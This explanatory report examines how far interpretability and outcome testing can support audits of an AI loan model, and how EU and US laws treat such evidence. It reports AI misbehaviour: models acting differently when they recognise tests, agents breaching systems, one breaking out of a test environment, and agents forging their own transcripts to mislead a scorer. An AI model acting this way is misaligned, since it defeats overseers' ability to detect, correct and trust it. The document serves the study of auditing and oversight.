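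## How strong would the evidence from an internal audit have to be?

An auditor's finding may settle whether a bank can go on using its loan model, so it has to be sound when the auditor reports it. Four tests cover most of what can go wrong:

| Test | Question about the loan model |
|---|---|
| Validity | Does the "neighbourhood" signal really carry the neighbourhood, and does the model work normally during the test? |
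| Completeness | How much of the computation behind the refusal did the auditor examine? |
| Repeatability | Would a second competent auditor report the same thing? |
| Stability | Is the finding still true after the bank updates the model? |

### Validity: interventions that change the mechanism

The best evidence so far that a model uses something inside it has come from changing that thing and watching the output. But Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University found in *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026) that an intervention can alter the mechanism it is meant to test. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in fixed written steps, such as 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541. They changed a digit so that the second step began with 611, and checked whether the model wrote 641. Across five kinds of step, the model followed the altered number only 39.3% of the time. Taken at face value,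 this suggests that the written steps often don't matter.

They then looked more closely at one step, where the model followed the altered number 21.1% of the time. They recorded the model's attention patterns in ordinary runs, with no altered digit, and imposed them on the altered runs. This raised the rate to 73.3%. Imposing patterns from other altered runs gave a rate of only 14.7%, so imposing a pattern doesn't by itself explain the rise. Apparently the inconsistency shifts the model's attention to other text, from which it recovers the original answer.

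An auditor who plants a false debt ratio in a chain of thought and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the ratio is irrelevant in ordinary use. Imposing attention is also an artificial change, so the 73.3% isn't the true figure either. The model could probably have done these sums without written steps, so the effect may differ on harder tasks. Kang and colleagues also cite evidence of the opposite error, in which changing activations that normally do nothing opens a dormant route to the output.

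A test can also go wrong because the auditor mislabels the signal. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B choose between two capital cities and found 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero cut the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The effect carried over to new questions. But the neurons had nearly the same value on every question, and swapping in their values from questions about other capitals hardly changed the answers. Setting them to zero had removed a constant that the network relies on, with no sign that it had removed information about any particular capital, so an auditor who called them "capital city" neurons because of the first test would have mislabeled them.

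The usual control, a comparison with random neurons, didn't expose this mistake. An auditor of the loan model should therefore replace a supposed neighbourhood signal with its value from a different neighbourhood, as well as trying to erase it.

### Several explanations for one answer

Even a valid explanation may be one of several. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. Several algorithms also passed a standard causal test perfectly.

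Yavuz found something similar in pretrained language models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had demonstrated that removing 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Building on this, Yavuz tested three smaller models on two-step questions of the same kind. Copying in 12 neurons' activations from the first half of the question made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases.

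Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the model's preference on their own. Two auditors could therefore each run a successful experiment on a different subset and name different neurons as the cause. Yavuz identified these pairs from the models' scores and didn't check them in generated text. The pairs were more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

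### Completeness: how much an attribution graph explains

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They write that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Part of the remainder comes from the transcoder. Anthropic's largest transcoder for this model had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, so it missed roughly a fifth of the activity. The graph represents the missing part as error nodes, which influence the answer but have no interpretation. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the substitute model matches the original exactly on a given prompt only because these nodes correct for every mismatch. It also describes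 an experiment in which removing error nodes severely disrupted the model.

The other large gap is attention. The original graphs take the attention patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph showed little more than the model copying the letter beside 1945. It didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right option. A graph for the loan model might likewise show that the debt ratio affected the decision, but not why the model attended to it.

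Two scores measure how much the error nodes leave unexplained. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by their importance, that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence on the output that an auditor can trace all the way back to the prompt. A representative graph from Anthropic's 2025 work scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Researchers prune graphs to make them readable, which lowers the scores. On another prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 that the default setting kept.

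Coverage has improved since then. In July 2025, an update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced a way to break down attention as well. The research group OpenMOSS has built graphs with interpretable attention, and Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, now generates such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a completeness of 0.95 and a replacement score of 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

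These are very small models, and a replacement score of 0.8 still leaves a fifth of the influence untraced, so an effect of the neighbourhood could go unnoticed there. The score's name is also misleading. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes it as a measure of how well the transcoder reconstructs the original's activity, not whether the substitute could replace the original and behave the same way by itself. Nobody appears to have published a newer estimate of the share of prompts that such graphs explain in a leading model.

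### Repeatability: would a second auditor agree?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether analysts who make different but defensible choices would report the same circuit. The test used GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The choices included how to search for the circuit, how to disable components and how to score the result. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the network the behaviour was located and how many components it involved.

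The disagreement rate is the chance that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

where *N* is the number of analyses and *n* is the number that gave each statement. If five of ten analyses point to early layers, three to late layers and two to middle layers, *F* is 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90, or about 69%. Mahale's result was 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the analyses, placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next, with 28.5%, placed it in late layers. Mahale proposes that a finding is fit to file only if a single statement accounts for nearly all defensible analyses, and even the loosest threshold was 80%.

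Agreeing on the scoring method alone reduced disagreement to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, it fell to 27.1%. Two auditors who followed a detailed common standard would probably disagree less often than the headline figure suggests, because many of Mahale's pairs differed in several choices at once. At equal size, the circuits were also more consistent than random ones. The study covers one task on a small model from 2019, so it can't give a disagreement rate for modern systems. It does show that a claim to have found the circuit isn't repeatable unless the auditor fixes the method in advance.

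The evidence for attribution graphs is more encouraging. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings. However, those groups knew which findings they were trying to reproduce, and a second auditor of a loan model might not.

### Stability: how long a finding lasts

Further training can invalidate a finding, as it did for many of Duan's probes, so an audit report covers only the version of the model the auditor tested.

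It is less clear how much reinforcement learning changes the way a model encodes concepts. Taylor, the first author of AISI's oversight survey, lists measuring this "representational drift" among the most useful projects for outside researchers. The survey recommends that developers forecast whether the properties they rely on will last, so that "safety arguments do not silently expire".

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

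An auditor may find no trace of discrimination because there is none, because the dictionary has no feature for it, because it lies in the error nodes, or because the model compensated for the intervention. How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on the detection rate. If *p* is the probability of a problem before the audit and *d* is the chance that the audit would detect it, then, ignoring false alarms,

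probability of a problem after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

If *p* is 10%, a clean result from an audit with a 90% detection rate lowers it to 1.1%. With a 15% detection rate, a clean result lowers it only to 8.6%. Anthropic's auditing agent achieved 15% at best on the planted motive without training data.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, treats proving a negative as a basic obstacle. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he asks whether someone would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before ruling out deception. One commenter replied that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. This would work in principle, but it requires an explanation that can replace the model. Another commenter estimated that the best existing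 explanations account for only 20% to 50% of the small parts they cover.

Auditors can also test behaviour directly and count failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an audit finds no failures in 300 cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. A bank that makes 10,000 loan decisions a year could therefore still make about 100 improper ones. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a failure.

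The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 2%. The cases must be independent. If the 300 applications are minor variations on ten templates, and the model treats all versions of a template alike, the audit effectively has only ten cases and the bound is 26%. The cases must also represent ordinary use.

A model that behaves differently when tested breaks the last two conditions. Suppose it discriminates in 5% of real decisions but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises all 300 cases, it will always pass, and a single fact about the test will have decided every result. If it recognises 90% of them, only 30 cases are informative, the auditor doesn't know which ones, and the model still has a 21% chance of passing.

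### Planted faults and natural ones

Published detection rates mostly come from planted faults, and the planted motive in the auditing game was unusually conspicuous. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the reward models' supposed preferences. It was active in all 100 short chats they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. A bias that a loan model learned from ordinary text may be spread over many weak associations and have no such feature.

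Even the planted motive didn't account for all of the behaviour it was meant to explain. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence came from ordinary recipe features, so training had apparently created a habit as well as the motive.

Taylor thinks auditors can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of it, but that faults outside a model's awareness are usually much harder to catch. Discrimination by the loan model could easily be outside its awareness. Planted faults may also be harder in one respect. A commenter on Nanda's essay points out that developers polish the outputs of released models much more than researchers polish those of their test models, so internal evidence may add more to an audit of a real product. Nobody can therefore say whether the published detection rates are too high or too low for a given natural fault.

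### Can interpretability provide assurance?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sets the most ambitious goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025): a "brain scan" that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He argues that judging a deceptive model by its behaviour is like asking people whether they are terrorists, because the answers may be informative but are clearly unreliable. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

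Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. He now thinks people who argue this apply a double standard, because they point out that a model can fake good behaviour but overlook that interpretability tools make serious errors even when a model hides nothing. He doubts that either interpretability or judging a model by its behaviour can provide high reliability against AI far more capable than people, though he is unsure what a breakthrough might change. He still wants interpretability as an additional layer, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. Two methods that each miss 30% of problems would together miss 9% if their errors were independent, but still 30% if they missed the same problems.

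In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the mechanistic programme as a whole. They compare AI models to weather systems, which meteorologists don't study molecule by molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also argue that compression would discard unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They think the field has a poor record. In one project, researchers spent months on a single task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and their explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, by finding and controlling patterns of activity across many neurons.

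The compression argument is convincing against attempts to explain a model completely. It is weaker against an audit of one question, such as whether the neighbourhood affected a refusal, because the auditor doesn't need to summarise everything else the model can do. The proposed alternative also relies on reading and steering directions in activations, so it has to pass the same four tests.

Nanda has since moved some way towards their position. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), he explained that his team was giving up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models in favour of work it could check on current ones. One reason was that simple steering had worked better than complex methods in Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes". AISI's May 2026 survey similarly described white-box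 methods as a promising backstop, with simple probes entering production use but more advanced techniques still too immature for most safety-critical work.

A new argument for the mechanistic programme also emerged in 2026. Yavuz cites an essay in which Goodfire argues that many individual neurons are already interpretable, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that many transcoder features are neurons "in disguise". If so, auditors might sometimes work with the original neurons and avoid the transcoder's reconstruction errors, but they would still have to deal with Yavuz's finding that different neurons can produce the same change.

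2027 is less than a month away, and the published results show that internal methods are still far from reliably detecting most problems. This doesn't refute Amodei's longer-term bet. For audits today, Nanda's position fits the evidence best, because internal methods have explained particular faults but have not provided enough evidence to clear a model overall.

### Which claims an auditor could defend

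The claims below run from the easiest to defend to the hardest.

| Claim about the loan model | What the auditor would need | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "This signal was present" | A probe that beats a random-label control on new applications | Supportable |
| "This signal affected the output" | A changed decision after swapping in a realistic value from another application, but not after swapping unrelated signals | Supportable for the components and version tested |
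| "The neighbourhood changes fewer than 1% of decisions" | At least 300 clean, independent and representative matched pairs | Supportable only if the model treats tests like real applications |
| "This was the main reason" | A comparison with every other important influence, separately and together | Rarely supportable, and only on short tasks |
| "No other reason was at work" | An account of the whole computation, including attention and error nodes | Unsupportable |

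Showing that a factor affected the output doesn't establish that it was the main reason. Suppose the model refuses whenever a score reaches 10, and the debt ratio adds 12 to it and the neighbourhood adds 11. Removing either one leaves the refusal in place, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Removing both would reverse the decision but wouldn't establish which was the main reason. Lindsey and colleagues found such overlap, with several parallel routes to the answer, on almost every prompt they examined. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named Michael Jordan's sport, for instance, one route depended on Jordan and another made the names of sports in general more likely.

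An auditor can rule out a large effect from one factor even if they can't rule out every other factor. For example, they might report that changing the applicant's neighbourhood reversed none of 300 matched decisions. Another auditor could check this, and neither would need to explain the rest of the network. The result would not rule out an effect from the applicant's name or any other factor they didn't test.

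## What do laws require, and can this evidence meet them?

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York require records, tests, incident reports and, for some decisions, reasons that the affected person can understand. None of them requires a mechanistic explanation, meaning an account of how a model computed its output. Auditors can already supply much of what these laws require. The hardest duty to meet, which predates language models, is a lender's duty to give its real reasons for refusing a loan.

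The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its rules for high-risk systems to a bank that uses a language model to assess borrowers. It applies separate rules for general-purpose models to the company that developed the model, and these are stricter for models that could cause harm on a large scale. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers.

### What the EU requires of a loan system

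The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists credit scoring that could deny people a loan among the high-risk uses. Four articles matter most for the refused loan:

| Article | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must automatically record events while it runs | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Users must be able to interpret the system's output, with the help of instructions | 2 December 2027 |
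| 14 | People must be able to oversee the system, override it and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | A person whom a decision harms can ask the system's user for an explanation | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |

A bank that turns a general-purpose model into a credit-scoring system counts as the provider of that system, so it also has to meet the design duties in Articles 12 to 14.

Those three articles were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management. High-risk AI inside regulated products,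 such as medical devices, has until August 2028.

It is unclear whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed sections.

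Article 12 doesn't mention chains of thought, and a log of inputs, outputs, times and model versions would probably satisfy it. Article 14 comes closest to requiring interpretability. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine. A fluent chain of thought could make that bias worse, because an employee who reads three sensible paragraphs about the debt ratio has little reason to ask about the neighbourhood.

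### Giving the real reason for a refusal

Article 86 entitles the applicant to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The model's reasoning may omit whatever produced a refusal, so a bank that copied it into a letter might not meet this requirement, even if the applicant found the letter clear.

Older laws are more explicit about this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles *actually* applied, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that a company could instead explain how far different personal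 data would have changed the result.

American lenders have a similar duty. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, either in its first notice or on request. The official commentary requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

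This is still a demanding standard, because it is easier to show that a factor made a difference than that it was the *main* reason. Suppose the model's chain of thought blames the debt ratio. The bank can run the application again with a lower ratio, then with a different neighbourhood, keeping everything else the same:

| With a lower debt ratio | In another neighbourhood | What the bank can conclude |
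|---|---|---|
| approved | refused | The debt ratio made a difference, and this change of neighbourhood alone did not |
| refused | approved | The neighbourhood made a difference, so the written reason is at best incomplete |
| approved | approved | The refusal depended on both |
| refused | refused | Something else was enough for a refusal, or either factor was enough alone, so the bank should change both together |

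The bank has to allow for the model's randomness and choose realistic changes, since a debt ratio of zero might get any applicant approved. The table covers only two factors, but it gives the kind of explanation the court described. A second auditor could repeat the test without access to the model's internals.

The bank may lack the evidence for even this test. Jankov and Piernot (2026) point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. If the bank rents its model from a developer, it may receive only a summary of the chain of thought, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the applicant complains. The bank's contract can require the developer to keep the old version available for some months.

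To test for discrimination across many applicants, a bank may also need data on ethnicity or religion, which EU law normally restricts. The Digital Omnibus lets more organisations, including users of high-risk systems, process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Legislators gave eligibility and risk-scoring tools as an example. This change would probably help the refused applicant more than any new right to look inside the model.

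### What developers have to do

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

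The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to developers whose models pose systemic risk, so it imposes nothing on the bank. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 in some other way. Signing doesn't prove compliance either. According to the Parliament's timeline, only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't yet requested any for general-purpose models.

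Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires developers to give evaluators the material for internal analysis, but not to explain the model. According to Apollo Research, adequate access for in-house evaluators includes chains of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients (which measure how small changes inside the model would affect its output) and the scores for each token. The Code also requires evaluators to reduce the risk that a model underperforms on purpose, and developers to leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests.

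Developers who sign the Code also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The report must cover changes that affect how well safeguards work, and the Code gives a less legible chain of thought as an example. Korbak and colleagues had urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the Code requires developers to file this kind of report with the AI Office. The dispute over how much of Astra's reasoning is written down would therefore belong in such a report.

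Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 has also let the AI Office evaluate models itself, either when a developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to cover activations, though it doesn't mention them. The unit that would do this work had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

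The American state laws depend more on publication:

| | EU: Article 55 and the Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties limited to developers with revenue above $500 million | Large developers, on similar thresholds |
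| Main documents | A safety framework and model reports, sent to the AI Office | A published safety framework and a published report on each new model | A published safety framework and model reports |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Evaluators' access to internals | As appropriate, under the Code | Not required | Not required |
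| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

California's SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish how far it involved outside evaluators, but the developer can lawfully report that it used none. Another part of the law depends on something like a motive. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model deletes a log, its chain of thought or activations could help the developer decide whether this was deception or a mistake, but a developer that doesn't examine them may find nothing to report.

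LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report incidents, but not to carry out a particular kind of investigation or keep particular evidence. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that similar incidents could go unreported under the EU's rules unless regulators interpret those rules with their purpose in mind.

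### Which evidence fits which duty

Each legal question below calls for a different mix of evidence.

| Legal question | Written reasoning | Internal evidence | Outcome testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in this case? (Article 12) | Adds detail to the log, if someone keeps the raw text | Available only if someone saved the activations or can repeat the run | Can't recover a past event |
| Can staff catch a bad decision? (Article 14) | May reveal an error, or lend a bad decision credibility | May pick out cases to review, with many false alarms | Shows how many planted errors the staff catch |
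| Why did the bank refuse this applicant? (Article 86, credit law) | Gives the reason the model wrote | Can show that a tested signal affected this run | Can show that changing a fact reverses the decision |
| Does the system discriminate? (equality law) | Offers leads, but silence proves little | Can show that a signal is present and able to affect decisions | Measures how often the decision changes |
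| Is the model safe to release? (Article 55) | May reveal plans or suspicion of a test | May reveal what the text omits, but can't clear the model | Shows behaviour under test, which may differ in real use |
| What caused an incident? (incident reports) | May record plans and stated causes | Could test those causes, if the developer kept the model | Shows whether the behaviour happens again |

In the loan case, outcome testing is the most useful evidence for the two rows that matter most to the applicant. Internal evidence matters more when deciding whether to release a powerful model, because testers can't safely try every outcome and the model may detect that it is being tested.

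### How much access should outside evaluators get?

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI, argued for giving evaluators deeper access to models. Their argument starts with the problem of measuring how much evaluation awareness affects a result. To do this, an evaluator has to edit the chain of thought or suppress a direction in the activations, and an ordinary programming interface allows neither.

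Apollo and AVERI propose that outside evaluators get at least the raw chain of thought, activations, permission to fine-tune the model, and versions with weaker safeguards. Safety training may suppress a dangerous tendency without removing it, and a version without that training could reveal it. If a developer uses steering to make its own tests seem real to the model, outside evaluators should be able to use it too. More generally, they should have the same access as in-house evaluators unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo and AVERI suggest that the EU could do this by issuing guidelines on Appendix 3.5 of the Code.

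Apollo's business is carrying out such evaluations, so it has an interest in the result. The argument for equal access is still strong, because when a developer bases a safety claim on activations, others have to trust its reading of them unless they have the same access and can check it. The proposal that evaluators should *always* assume awareness of being tested affects the results is harder to accept as a general rule, because a matched test of loan applications in a bank's ordinary format may not look like a test.

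Developers have real reasons to limit evaluators' access. A version of the model with few safeguards could help an evaluator, or a thief who stole it from the evaluator, carry out a cyberattack. Detailed activations may help a competitor copy the model, and real transcripts can contain users' private data. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) reports that companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security when they restrict access, and that limited access makes it easier for them to misrepresent how well their systems work.

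Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe the same trade-off for a company's own auditors: technical access makes an audit better and a leak more damaging. They list several ways to manage it:

- Tiered access gives more sensitive material only to auditors who need it.
- In a clean room, the auditor works with the material in a controlled environment.
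- Limits on time and on the number of queries make it harder to copy a model.

Apollo and AVERI similarly propose isolated evaluation environments and leave the technical details to researchers. An auditor could, for example, submit a probe, have it run on the developer's machines and receive only the scores.

With such an arrangement, security is a good reason to withhold the model's weights but a weak one for refusing all internal access. A trade secrecy claim needn't settle the question either. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice held that a company making such a claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

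When the developer controls the room, however, the auditor has to trust that it contains the right model and a complete set of records. Mint Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. An auditor should therefore be able to check that the model under test matches the one in use, for instance by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the weights.

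### Public bodies or private firms?

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for guidance in nine auditing regimes from other high-risk industries. Public bodies were more involved when the information was sensitive, the risks were uncertain, checking a company's claims was costly, and a failure could hurt many outsiders. In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the auditors.

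By this reasoning, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need white-box access. Under public oversight, private firms could handle governance and security audits, as well as tests that use only a model's outputs. Their study describes how other industries divide the work but doesn't measure which arrangement catches more problems.

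The main argument for private auditors is that they can specialise and expand quickly, but the main objection is that a developer who chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. A regulator could weaken auditors' incentive to be lenient by assigning them from an approved pool and charging developers a fee.

Public bodies avoid this conflict of interest but need enough skilled people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of auditing staff. The EU's evaluation unit has 36. In the Digital Omnibus, legislators ask the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent experts, subject to the ordinary budget process. For now, the office would probably have to appoint outside experts for any large white-box investigation.

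Internal auditors are a useful addition because they already work inside the company and report to its board. The Code also requires developers to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance. Gomez and colleagues warn that audits of the model itself go out of date fastest, citing major releases about every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit would examine roughly one release in three. But internal auditors work for the developer, so they shouldn't be the only people who check its claims.

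Someone other than the auditor has to act on an audit's findings. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) points out that audits produce information but don't guarantee accountability. A private evaluator can publish a bad result, but only a public authority can fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model.

### Does accountability require readable reasoning?

O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI that cannot be monitored undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise. They begin with incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

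Readable reasoning helps most with two parts of accountability: stopping harm in time and deciding who was responsible. On the first, OpenAI estimated that its system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the system wasn't running.

Liability often depends on what someone knew or intended. An agent might break into a company's server because a user asked it to, because its training had rewarded such behaviour, or because it misread an instruction. The record of its actions could look the same in all three cases, though a different party might be to blame in each. Without readable reasoning, the company would have more trouble proving its claim, and the developer could more easily blame the user.

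One way for a court to judge an AI agent is to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have broken the law. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues that this comparison becomes harder if the agent communicates in an artificial language or reasons in its activations, because judges and jurors would have few similar human cases to draw on.

The Hugging Face investigation also shows how unreliable written evidence can be. Investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to forge or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of the total, contained successfully forged tool calls. The investigators found small forgeries but couldn't rule out better ones.

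Nobody seems to have checked this evidence against the model's activations. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in either METR's report or OpenAI's, and neither the investigators nor OpenAI's researchers could query the main model by then. Current tools might not have explained such a long episode anyway, but nobody can try better tools later if the developer doesn't keep the model.

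*The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) argues, by contrast, that mechanistic evidence can help explain how a system works but shouldn't decide whether people may use it. It says that a regulator doesn't need to see inside a system if people can independently check its outputs, and that a transparent system still isn't safe to use if nobody limits its purpose, monitors it, answers for it or can withdraw it. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) also calls for more emphasis on monitoring outcomes.

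This view is mostly right for the loan model, because matched applications can measure discrimination and a rule about outcomes is easier to enforce than a rule about circuits. It is less convincing for agents that work for days with access to other people's systems, because the harm happens before anyone can measure the outcome. Readable reasoning is worth protecting for such agents, though it can't be the only safeguard.

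### Monitoring models in use

Tests before release can't settle the matter for the loan model either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reached a similar conclusion in March 2026 in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao, Keller and colleagues cite evaluation awareness and add that most tests take place in controlled settings, which can't reproduce the conditions of real use.

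Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is dependable, how people interact with it, security, compliance, and large-scale effects on society. A bank might track its refusal rates by neighbourhood, how often staff overrule the model, and whether either figure changes after an update. They found that validated methods are still at an early stage. Difficulties include detecting gradual changes, keeping logs across many connected systems, and identifying deceptive behaviour. Their report documents these problems for others to solve and sets no requirements.

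Banks have more experience checking models than most companies do. In guidance from 2011, US bank regulators described three parts of checking a model: judging whether its design is sound, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Monitoring also works well for a language model. Judging the design is much harder, since nobody can list the rules that the model follows. A lender can compare predictions with results only for the loans it approved. In the EU, a bank's financial supervisor will normally also enforce the AI Act's high-risk rules for that bank, so the same officials could ask for all of this evidence together.

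### What a regulator could require now

A financial regulator could reasonably require a bank to do the following:

- Keep the input, output, settings, model version and any available reasoning for each decision until the time for complaints has passed.
- Test matched applications before using the model and after every update, and report the number of independent cases along with the result.
- Check a stated reason by changing the relevant fact before sending it to a refused applicant.

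If the bank can't confirm the reason for a refusal, it shouldn't let the model make the decision. It could use the model only to extract figures from documents, then apply a fixed, published rule to those figures itself. The bank would then know which rule produced the refusal, and would need to test only whether the model extracts figures equally well for all applicants.

A regulator could require developers of the most capable models to produce a monitorability report in a standard form, give independent evaluators equal access in a protected environment, and preserve the model and raw transcripts after a serious incident. It can't yet set a sensible minimum monitorability score because scores depend too heavily on the test. But it could require developers to repeat the same tests on each new model and explain any decline.

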